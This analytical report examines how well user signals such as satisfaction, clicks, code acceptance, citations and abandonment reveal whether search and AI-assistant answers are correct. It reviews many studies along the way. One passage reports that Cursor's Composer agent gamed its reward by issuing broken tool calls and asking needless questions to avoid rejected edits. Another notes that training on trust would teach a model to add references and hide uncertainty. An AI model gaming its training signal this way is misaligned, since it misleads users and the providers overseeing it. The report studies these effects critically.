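The correlation between relevance and satisfaction was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives 0.53, so relevance accounted for about half of the variation in satisfaction. Two adjustments raised the correlation to over 0.82, or about two thirds of the variation. One gave much more weight to the first result when the query was navigational. The other counted events such as clicks during the session. According to *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008), a blog post on the paper, the second adjustment helped only slightly, and navigational queries were the only type that seemed to need special handling.

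That makes sense if people judge a navigational search by whether the first link is the right one. In an informational search, a good second or third result can make up for a poor first one.

Sirotkin accepts the correlation but doubts that it helps with the decisions engineers make, which are usually about small changes. Excluding misspelled queries, for more than 90% of queries there was at least one other query with more relevant results but a less satisfied searcher. A score can separate very good results from very bad ones and still move in the wrong direction after a minor change to the ranker.

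Nobody checked whether the raters ended up with true beliefs. This omission matters a lot for informational queries but hardly at all for navigational ones.

### Satisfied searchers with wrong answers

Singer, Norbisrath and Lewandowski (2012), in *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome*, checked whether searchers could judge their own success. They recruited adults aged 18 to 59 in Hamburg, instead of the usual students, and got usable data from 56 of them. Each had three hours for twelve search tasks. Six were simple, such as finding when the composer of *The Magic Flute* was born, and six were complex, such as collecting facts about politics and living conditions in Kazakhstan for someone who might move there. After each task, participants said whether they had found the correct information, and the researchers graded their written answers.

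The two verdicts matched for 88% of the simple tasks and 60% of the complex ones. Participants got 158 of the 336 complex tasks right (47%). Singer and colleagues suggest that the trouble with complex searches may be that people find results that only seem correct, which could explain why people are generally content with web search.

Neither match rate measures how well people spot errors. If most answers to the simple tasks were right, someone who always said "yes, I found it" would match the graders most of the time without checking anything. The complex tasks had no single right answer, so graders compared each response with a model solution and marked it down for missing aspects. Some of the responses that failed were therefore incomplete rather than false.

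In an experiment reported in *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), searchers rated their own satisfaction and experts in the subject judged whether they had succeeded. According to a talk of the same name by Matsumura (2018), searchers were satisfied but had failed in 28.3% of cases and had succeeded but were dissatisfied in 12.0%, so satisfaction and success did not match in 40.3% of cases.

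Those two numbers are enough to put a ceiling on how informative satisfaction was. Let *x* be the percentage of cases in which the searcher succeeded and was satisfied. Successes then make up *x* + 12.0 and failures 88.0 − *x*, so

correctness-sensitivity = x ÷ (x + 12.0) − 28.3 ÷ (88.0 − x)

The expression peaks at about 0.23, when *x* is near 27, so satisfaction can't have been more sensitive to success than that, whatever the true split. This limit is higher than the 0.10 for the weak thumbs-up in the first section's example, but far below the 0.80 for the sharp signal. It applies to laboratory tasks that experts could grade, and satisfaction would probably be more sensitive to success in a quick factual lookup.

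Health questions are a harder case, because few searchers can test an answer and many hope for a particular one. In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), Ryen White of Microsoft studied yes-or-no health questions, such as whether a treatment helps with a condition. He used a survey about past searches, human labels of a search engine's results and the engine's logs. Compared with a consensus of physicians, both searchers and the engine's results favoured "yes" too often. About half the answers people settled on were wrong, roughly the error rate of random guessing.

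These errors feed back into the ranker. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, a later study, points out that people's existing beliefs affect which results they select, and that adding up those selections can skew rankings learned from clicks. If most searchers expect a remedy to work, pages that recommend it collect more clicks, and later searchers see those pages first. This is bias as the first section defines it, so more clicks only reinforce it.

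### What people ask assistants for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) is the best public breakdown of chat use. Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, grouping requests by topic. The table lists their larger categories and adds this report's judgment of whether the user can check the answer.

| Request | Share of messages | How a user could check | When the check usually comes | What the provider can see |
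|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.2% | Run the code | Minutes, but months for some bugs | Edits and test runs, if the assistant is in the editor |
| Calculation | 3.0% | Work it out another way | At once or never | Usually nothing |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | Follow the steps | Minutes to weeks | A complaint, if the user returns |
| Tutoring and teaching | 10.2% | Sit a test or ask a teacher | Days, or never | Usually nothing |
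| Specific information | 18.3% | Consult a reliable source | Often never | A correction, if the user notices |
| Health, fitness, beauty and self-care | 5.7% | Wait and see | Months, with an unclear result | Very little |
| Writing, editing and translation | 28.1% | Read it | At once for tone, often never for facts | Requests for changes |

These rows cover 78% of messages. The rest includes images, product searches and small talk.

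Programming and calculation together make up about 7% of ordinary consumer use of ChatGPT, less than the lowest estimate for navigational search. This excludes code that people write through specialised tools. But in Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations with Claude. On Search Arena, where people compare assistants that search the web, factual lookups were 19.3% of prompts. All of these figures are more than a year old, and the shares have probably changed since.

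Arithmetic is easy to check with a calculator, but people give sums to an assistant to avoid doing them. If the assistant gets someone's share of a restaurant bill wrong, people notice only if the share is wildly off or somebody at the table works it out again.

Users test an assistant's instructions by following them, but the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose our cook asks how long to boil lentils at 3,000 metres, follows the answer and finds them still hard. The answer may have been wrong, the lentils may have been old, or the pot may have had no lid. Success is also ambiguous, because most colds clear up within a couple of weeks whatever the assistant recommended.

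Advice on whether to take a job or how to treat back pain is harder to check, because the user never finds out how the other choice would have gone.

Writing requests can resemble navigational searches. Someone who asks for a friendlier email is the authority on whether it sounds friendlier, just as someone who types "haaretz" is the authority on which site they meant. If the user uses the email without changes, that is good evidence that the assistant did what they wanted. A model can reasonably learn about tone from this kind of approval, but not about factual accuracy. A summary can read well and still misreport the document, and someone who asks for a translation often can't read the result.

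### Accepted and rejected code

Code is the closest counterpart to navigational search, because the user can run it and because some products record what happens next.

The Tab model in Cursor's code editor predicts a programmer's next change and displays it. Programmers accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that it takes one and a half to two hours to go from collecting users' reactions to releasing a retrained model.

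Unwanted suggestions interrupt the programmer, so the model should sometimes suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate filter for this. Cursor cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that the filter scored each suggestion using 11 pieces of information, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model itself to avoid bad suggestions, using a policy gradient method, which makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely.

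According to a summary by Plushcap, Cursor wanted the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was at least 25%. Rewards can produce such a threshold without anyone programming it in. Give the model 0.75 when the user accepts, −0.25 when the user rejects and 0 when it suggests nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, then

expected reward for suggesting = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

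Suggesting beats silence exactly when *p* is above 25%.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. This helps programmers, but it isn't evidence that the accepted code became more correct.

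The signal is also less precise than the labels "accepted" and "rejected" suggest. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* gives an example based on an open-source coding assistant. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while doing anything else, or not pressing Tab within ten seconds, counts as rejection. Users who are interrupted or still reading when the time runs out are therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion.

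A programmer presses Tab to accept a code suggestion before running it, so acceptance usually means that the suggestion looks right or is close enough to fix. Suppose a developer writing an app for mountain cooks accepts a line that calculates the boiling point of water as 100 minus the altitude in metres divided by 750. The developer tests it for sea level and gets 100 °C, which is correct. At 3,000 metres it would give 96 °C instead of about 90 °C, but the developer never tests that altitude. Running code tests only the cases that somebody tries, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years in a program that otherwise works as its users expect.

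Later signals are better evidence of correctness. If the programmer deletes the line an hour later, something was probably wrong with it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model produced a 20% increase in characters that programmers accepted and kept, and a 12% increase in the acceptance rate. Counting retained text penalises suggestions that look good at first but are later deleted. It can still miss the boiling-point error, because programmers keep code they believe is correct.

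Cursor later used the approach for Composer, an agent that edits code over many steps. According to daily.dev's summary of the results for version 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% sooner. These gains are modest. Whether edits persist and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups are both closer to a test of whether the code worked than a press of the Tab key is.

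Composer also learned to score well without writing better code. It issued broken tool calls (malformed commands to the software around it), which spared it negative rewards. It also put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since an edit it hadn't made couldn't be rejected. So even where outcomes are unusually easy to check, a model can learn to avoid the check. According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, each retrained version must also pass the company's own benchmark before release, a second measurement whose role is a little like that of Google's raters.

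### Checks that come late or never

An answer that users could check in principle is no help to the provider if they don't, or if they do it after leaving. A simple model shows how fast the signal fades. Suppose people who check an answer before reacting approve 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while everyone else approves 80% of both. Then

correctness-sensitivity = share who check × 0.80

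If everyone checks, the figure is 0.80. If one person in ten does, it is 0.08, slightly below even the weak thumbs-up.

The formula assumes that people check right and wrong answers equally often. If errors look suspicious, people will check them more, and the signal improves. For example, if people check 10% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, correctness-sensitivity rises from 0.08 to 0.22. A date in the wrong century looks suspicious enough to prompt a check, but a boiling point that is six degrees too high probably doesn't.

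Delay causes a similar problem. A user who gives a recipe a thumbs-up on Monday and cooks it on Saturday is unlikely to change the rating if the dish fails. If the user opens a new conversation to ask what went wrong, the provider could in principle connect the two, but it would have to work out that the second conversation is about the first answer and that the answer caused the failure. Navigational search doesn't have this problem, because the user sees whether the page is the right one before doing anything else.

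Search engines also don't learn whether the user got a correct answer to most informational queries, such as how long to cook lentils. But search had a large group of queries whose results almost every user checked immediately, and a consumer chat product has a much smaller one. Lessons from that group may not transfer to other requests. Learning that one link is the right target for "haaretz" improves that result without improving the engine's results for health questions. Similarly, an assistant that learns to write working code doesn't learn from this which medical treatments work.

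### Where assistants can see more

In some cases an assistant's provider can learn more about the outcome than a search company could. When a programmer searches for an error message and clicks on a forum post, the click doesn't show whether the code in the post worked. An assistant inside the editor can record the programmer pasting the code, running it, getting an error and fixing it. An agent that runs the tests itself has the result in its log, even without user feedback.

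Broder noticed the same limitation in transactional searches. Shoppers care about the price, the service and the quality of the goods, but a general search engine usually has no access to this information. An assistant that makes the purchase or books the table for the user could record whether the order went through and whether the user cancelled it, but a completed booking doesn't show that the restaurant was good.

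Providers can also check answers to checkable requests without waiting for users. Software can run a program against thousands of tests or compare a sum with the known answer, and providers train models on problems of this kind. For code and mathematics, these automatic checks, which are not usage signals, partly fill the role that paid raters filled in search. They can catch an error that every user missed, provided that somebody has written the right test. A test at 3,000 metres would have exposed the faulty boiling-point formula immediately.

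This overlap is a problem for the argument that usage will make assistants accurate. Users' reactions follow correctness most closely on requests that software can largely check too, so the provider needs those reactions least there. It needs them most on questions such as whether a treatment works, where no program can test the answer by running it and where people in White's study were wrong about half the time.

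## Visible sources and citations

People who can't test a claim can still judge it by its source. A cook who can't measure a boiling point may trust a university's physics department over a stranger's blog. Search users can make this judgment before they click because the results page names each site, but an assistant's users can make it only if the assistant shows its sources. Showing sources lets people check an answer, though it can also lead people to accept it without checking.

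### What a searcher knows before clicking

Suppose the cook's results page lists a university physics page whose extract gives 90 °C, a camping blog whose extract gives 96 °C, and a forum thread whose extract gives no figure. Before clicking, the cook knows which sites are listed, roughly what each says, and that two of them disagree. If the cook picks the physics page because a university runs it, the click reflects a judgment about reliability that the cook could make without knowing anything about vapour pressure.

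Over many searches, clicks like this favour correct pages as long as reputable sites are right more often than others. This can happen even on questions that no searcher can test. But people may also pick a site because they have heard of it, its name sounds official or it usually agrees with them, and a ranker that learns from their clicks will move that site up for everyone. Researchers can't tell from a click log alone how much reputation affects clicks, because Google also scores sites for trustworthiness and so tends to place reputable ones higher anyway.

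When an answer cites no sources, the only reputation users can judge it by is the assistant's. That reputation is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help users tell them apart.

Inline citations bring back the site names and add a link for checking, but they leave out the competing results. If an assistant answers "about 96 °C" and cites the camping blog, it has chosen the source for the cook, who never learns that a university page disagrees.

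### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of them produced an AI summary.

| What the person did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
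| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure is approximate. Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March. Pew also counted only the first three links in each summary.

The drop from 15% to 8% doesn't show that summaries stop people clicking, because Google shows them for particular kinds of search. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries in seven countries and got an AI answer for 49% of questions and 4% of navigational queries. People who type a site's name usually click on it, which raises the click rate on pages without summaries. (The next section covers a field experiment that tests the effect directly.)

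Whatever the cause, few people use the links to check a summary. In the simple model from the previous section, correctness-sensitivity was 0.80 times the share of people who check before reacting. If the only people who check are those who open a cited source, it comes to 0.008. Counting every click on any link as a check raises it to about 0.07. Some people will recognise an error without opening anything, so the true figure could be higher.

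### Votes for cited answers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of 24,069 conversations, with 12,652 votes on cited answers. For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a website put their own questions to two anonymous assistants that could search the web, then could vote for the better answer.

To find out what the voters liked, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model by adding a term, β × *d*, to the difference between the two assistants' scores. Here *d* is how far answer A exceeds answer B on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is the weight that voters seem to give it. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. Between two equally strong assistants, a lead of one unit would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. (The researchers rescaled each feature, so a unit is not a single citation.)

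A language model then split the answers from about 780 conversations into claims, read the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting its claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so voters rewarded them almost equally. The effect of contradicting citations was not statistically significant. Voters may have noticed some contradictions, or there may have been too few contradicting citations to measure an effect.

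A voter would have had to open and read the cited page to notice many of the irrelevant citations. Some pages were loosely related to the claim, and some claims went slightly beyond what the page said.

The analysis is correlational. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and voters favoured length even more strongly (0.334), so some of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for thorough answers. The labels also depend on how one model classified the pages, although people checked a sample.

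Researchers voted differently on a similar site for questions about scientific literature, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built for *SciArena*. They recruited 102 researchers to vote in the first phase, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. Both models in a pair received the same 30 passages from papers, and the site removed bold type and bullet points from their answers. A language model labelled the citations in the answers for 3,000 of the votes.

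| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | included above |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena a bad citation cost an answer about as much as a good one gained it, and the sheer number hardly mattered.

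Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and added 169 from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, with annotators at PhD level. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different papers score 2. Three citations to one paper and one to another score 0.81.

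On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. On ResearchQA, the figures were 11.7 points higher and 6.5 points lower. The negative results for the number of citations need not conflict with SciArena's own small positive coefficient, which came from many of the same votes, because Hou and colleagues held diversity constant. Adding citations without adding diversity mostly means citing the same papers again.

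The ResearchQA judges also penalised mismatches between citations and the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A mismatch is a citation number with no entry in the list, or an entry that the text never cites. A careful reader can spot one without opening a paper, so the penalty shows that the judges paid attention to citations, but not that they checked whether the papers supported the claims.

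Providers often use language models in place of human judges, so Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open models, without the sources. None of the models clearly penalized mismatches the way the human judges had. When the researchers altered the reference lists, shuffling the words in titles or changing publication years lowered an answer's score by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Readers who want to check a claim need a working link more than a tidy title, yet attaching the links to the wrong titles lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for only two of the models.

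### Experiments that vary the sources

Votes can't show whether citations cause approval. For that, researchers have to add or remove sources while keeping the answer the same.

Li and Aral tested whether references affect trust in AI answers, using a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy it was. Adding references raised trust by as much when the references were invented or the links broken as when they were valid. The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for those who had never worked in technology.

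The text stayed the same, so its accuracy can't explain the extra trust. This is a clear example of what the first section called the advantage from everything else. Highlighting low-confidence passages lowered trust. If a provider trained a model on trust alone, the model would therefore learn to add references and hide uncertainty.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some one and some five. The citations were either pages that a web search had found for the answer or random pages from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones did, which Li and Aral's result would not predict.

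The difference may depend on how easily people could spot bad references. In Ding and colleagues' study, hovering over a citation showed its web address. An address taken from someone else's question about football looks wrong under an answer about tax, but an invented reference can look right. Participants inspected the citations for only 9.8% of answers that had them. When they inspected random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citations (7.55 against 7.73).

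Unlike the previous two experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared right answers with wrong ones. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, each with an answer from an assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with a paragraph of explanation, and half came with three links, in every combination. The links were real and mostly accurate.

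The table shows how often people adopted Theta's answer, and how often they said they were satisfied and had no follow-up question. Correctness-sensitivity is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates for right and wrong answers.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Adopted a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
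| Difference | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
| Satisfied with a right answer | 28.6% | 71.8% | 65.6% | 87.3% |
| Satisfied with a wrong answer | 34.7% | 72.4% | 52.9% | 74.4% |
| Difference | −6.1 | −0.6 | +12.7 | +12.9 |

The figures for bare answers are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The important comparison is between columns. Sources improved both measures, and without an explanation they cut the adoption of wrong answers by ten points. They also made people more satisfied with wrong answers, from 34.7% to 52.9% when there was no explanation, although satisfaction with right answers rose more.

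Explanations made people more willing to adopt both right and wrong answers, except for the few explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave population figures that come to about half, not two thirds. People adopted wrong answers with such explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. So readers can sometimes catch an error without a source if the explanation is inconsistent.

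Most of the benefit of sources seems to come from people who opened them, though 189 of the 308 never did. When participants opened a source, they adopted right answers about 19 points more often than wrong ones. When links were present but participants opened none, the difference was −1 point. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even they adopted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the links mostly led to accurate information.

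*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for claims about data. In two online experiments, the chatbot linked each claim to the analysis steps behind it, which readers could open. With these links, readers tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation. Showing the code instead did not lower the ratings of incorrect claims as much, presumably because the steps were easier to follow.

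### Why the researchers voted differently

Expertise may explain the gap between Search Arena and SciArena. A researcher who already knows a cited paper may notice, without opening it, that the answer misreports it. This fits Li and Aral's finding that references impress less educated people more, but SciArena's researchers also differed from Search Arena's public in other ways.

Ease of access to the sources might explain the gap. Finding one sentence on a long web page takes more effort than reading an abstract, and the chatbot experiments with data suggest that people catch more errors when the evidence is easy to read. Access alone can't explain the gap, because Search Arena's answers also cited pages that users could look up.

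Care varies enormously from one setting to another.

| Setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Pew Research Center) | Visits in which people clicked a source in the AI summary | 1% |
| Online study with people's own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Cited answers whose citations people inspected | 9.8% |
| Online experiment with right and wrong answers (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | Answers with sources where people opened at least one | 25.8% |
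| Observed sessions in which people thought aloud (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | Rate of source clicking | 63.8% |

These measures differ, so the exact ratios mean little. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because people check more when they've been asked to get the answer right, and more still when a researcher is watching. SciArena's first voters had an hour of training and knew the quality of their judgments mattered. When they judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

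The type of question probably explains less. On Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect for requests for guidance, such as how to fix a bug, perhaps because people can try the instructions out. SciArena's questions were mostly about concepts, recent progress and open problems, which are closer to analysis than to guidance. Yet long lists of citations did not especially impress researchers, though they should have if the type of question were decisive.

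Some of the gap may come from how Zhao and colleagues categorized citations, not from the voters. They put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so contradictions could account for much of its negative coefficient. Expertise and care are both plausible explanations for the rest. Separating them would take an experiment in which members of the public and researchers judged the same answers under the same instructions.

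Researchers are also a small share of any assistant's users. For a consumer product, Search Arena's voters are a better guide, though they aren't typical users either, since they came to the website to compare answers.

### Whether the citations support the answers

Opening a source helps only if it contains evidence that supports the answer. Oumi, an AI startup, tested this on Google's AI Overviews in 2026. According to Search Engine Land, it ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% after the switch to Gemini 3.

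The citations got worse over the same period. The Decoder reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Combined with the accuracy rates, this means the share of all summaries that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

"Not fully supported" is a strict standard, since a page may confirm the main fact but omit a detail. SimpleQA's questions are also harder and more obscure than most things people look up. Still, the test shows that accuracy or citation quality can improve while the other gets worse, so users can't take one as evidence of the other.

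Poor citations also weaken the signal from the most careful users. A user who opens every link and approves only answers that the pages fully support would approve 63% of Gemini 2's correct answers, but only 44% of Gemini 3's. Even if this user rejected every wrong answer, the correctness-sensitivity of their approval would fall from 0.63 to 0.44, although Gemini 3's answers were more accurate.

The names of the sites helped only a little in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Facebook, the second most common source in the test, appeared with 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, so a Facebook link was at most a weak sign of an error. On Search Arena, answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media tended to get slightly more votes, and those that cited Wikipedia slightly fewer. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the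 question or out of date for news, so some of these votes may have been sensible.

### When approval of cited answers is informative

Citations can make users' approval depend more on whether an answer is correct and still lead a provider to choose the worse assistant. The satisfaction rates from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment show how. Suppose four assistants all explain their answers and users react as the participants did.

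| | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without sources | 72.0% satisfied | 71.9% satisfied |
| With sources | 83.4% satisfied | 86.0% satisfied |

Satisfaction doesn't indicate which assistant is more accurate unless both show sources. The more accurate one then scores 2.6 points higher, a difference a large provider could easily measure. But the less accurate assistant with sources scores more than 11 points higher than the more accurate one without them. Satisfaction is therefore a better guide to accuracy when both assistants cite equally well than when only one cites sources.

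Those figures apply only if the links are real and mostly accurate. If the links are broken or irrelevant, the extra approval may well remain, as it did in Li and Aral's experiment, but users can no longer use the links to tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant trained on that approval learns to add citations whether or not they support its claims. Oumi's results are consistent with this, but the test doesn't show that training on approval caused the decline.

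Clicks on citations are also hard to use as training data, because they may be a sign of doubt, whereas a click on a search result is a choice in favour of that page. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted an answer less when they had inspected its citations, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that those who opened a source rated the answer's justification lower. Li and Aral, however, found that people who trusted AI answers more also clicked more, but spent less time on the answers. A provider that counted every citation click as favourable would sometimes reward answers that people suspected were wrong.

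Users' ratings are more useful when they have opened a source. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, participants who had opened one rated the justification of correct answers 0.96 points higher than that of wrong ones on a seven-point scale. For those who opened nothing, the difference was 0.42. A provider could give more weight to ratings from people who opened a source, but it would then be learning from a small and unusually careful minority. It could also show the relevant passage next to the claim, so that users can check it in seconds.

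Software can also check citations, much as Search Arena's labelling model did, and a provider could withhold credit for any that don't support the claim. That would stop an assistant from winning approval with irrelevant links, but it would not catch a mistaken source. If the assistant tells the cook that water boils at 96 °C and cites the camping blog, the citation would pass because the blog gives that figure.

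## What users do after the answer: leaving, replying and coming back

Few people open a source to check an answer, but everyone either leaves or writes another message after reading it. A provider can record which they do, and whether they return later, without asking for a rating.

### Leaving without a click

Search engineers at first treated *abandonment*, leaving a results page without clicking, as a sign of failure. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, explain that this changed when engines began putting answers on the results page. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate has no reason to click.

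*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) distinguishes good abandonment, in which users leave without clicking because the results page met their need, from bad abandonment, in which they give up. The researchers, all at Google, sampled queries from the US, Japan and China that no click or further query had followed within 24 hours. They couldn't tell from the logs what people had wanted or whether they had found it, so they read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. Such a page could give the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, but it couldn't satisfy someone who wanted to download free ringtones.

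By this test, at most 55% of abandoned queries on American phones and 32% on American computers could have been good abandonment. The lowest figure was 19%, for computers in Japan. Li and colleagues also examined the pages Google returned and judged that they clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of these answerable queries on phones and 56% on computers. They checked only whether the page contained an answer, so a page with an outdated taxi fare would probably have passed.

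Khabsa and colleagues say that predicting which abandonments are good is a hard problem. It is even harder in chat, where conversations normally end with the user leaving. A cook who reads the correct answer, "about 90 °C", closes the app, and so does one who reads "about 96 °C" and believes it. A third cook, whose thermometer shows that 96 °C is wrong, may also close the app and look elsewhere.

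Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and users notice a quarter of the errors. Half of the users who notice no error leave at once, and nearly all the others make another request. Half of those who notice an error give up and leave, and the rest complain. A few users also complain about right answers.

| What the user does | 800 right answers | 150 unnoticed errors | 50 noticed errors |
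|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 400 | 75 | 25 |
| Makes another request | 384 | 75 | 0 |
| Complains | 16 | 0 | 25 |

Of the 500 answers after which people left, 400 were right. That is 80%, the same as for all answers, so leaving tells the provider nothing about correctness. More generally, if leaving counts as a favourable signal,

correctness-sensitivity = share of errors noticed × (leaving rate of people who see nothing wrong − leaving rate of people who notice an error)

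The second factor can be positive or negative, depending on whether annoyed users tend to argue or leave. But if people notice few errors, the result is close to zero either way.

### Hiding Google's summaries

The Pew figures on clicks couldn't show whether AI Overviews cause people to stop clicking, but a randomised experiment can. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

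The researchers revised their April draft in June. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the revised version covers 68,089 searches by these two groups. About 41% of the searches triggered a summary, including summaries that the extension hid. On these searches, people who saw the summary made 0.37 unpaid clicks to other websites per search, compared with 0.62 for people who didn't see it. (The April draft gave 0.38 and 0.61.) People made no such clicks on 73% of the searches where the summary was shown and 54% of those where it was hidden. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the summaries caused the difference.

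In a survey afterwards, both groups gave similar ratings, about 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. Someone judging by clicks alone would have seen a large difference. They would conclude that summaries had made Google much worse if they counted every search without a click as a failure, or much better if they counted all of them as good abandonment.

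The survey may have missed a small benefit. In Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal said people were recalling two weeks of searches and might have forgotten a slight gain in convenience. The effect on clicks looks more reliable. Sen said on the same podcast that the results were consistent when the researchers later swapped the two groups' conditions.

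Agarwal and Sen did not measure accuracy. The study's public registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), describes outcomes such as clicks and time spent. So the experiment shows that summaries make people leave without showing how many of them leave with a correct answer. For every 100 searches with a summary, about 19 more ended without a click. If the summaries were right 91% of the time, as in Oumi's test of Gemini 3, about 17 of those 19 searches would end with a right answer and two with a wrong one, and the log would look the same for all of them. (Oumi's questions were unusually hard, and some people who click on a website also find a wrong answer there.)

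Summaries also reduce the click data that the ranker learns from. Across all searches in the April draft, including those without a summary, people made 0.64 clicks per search when the extension hid summaries and 0.52 when Google could show them, a drop of about a fifth. The lost clicks seem to have been typical, since PPC Land reports that hiding the summaries made no meaningful difference to how often people pressed the back button or left a site within ten seconds, or to how long they stayed. The drop was clear for informational queries, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect for navigational ones, where a click is closest to a test of the result.

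The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, for every query. They made fewer clicks than the control group and rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale. Many dropped out by uninstalling the extension or adding a code to their searches that brought back plain web results. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, so these results are only exploratory. The participants also hadn't chosen to use an assistant, and the extension forced them to use a chat interface even to find a website.

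### What people write back

A chat user can respond to a wrong answer by writing "that's too high", giving the right number or pasting the error message that the assistant's code produced. Such a reply shows what went wrong, which a searcher has no way to report on a results page.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use a scheme with five kinds of feedback:

- praise
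- rephrasing the request
- saying that the answer was wrong
- saying what was wrong and how to fix it
- asking for something the answer left out

Researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these conversations, 34 came from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Feedback appeared in 165 of the 179 labelled messages from WildChat.

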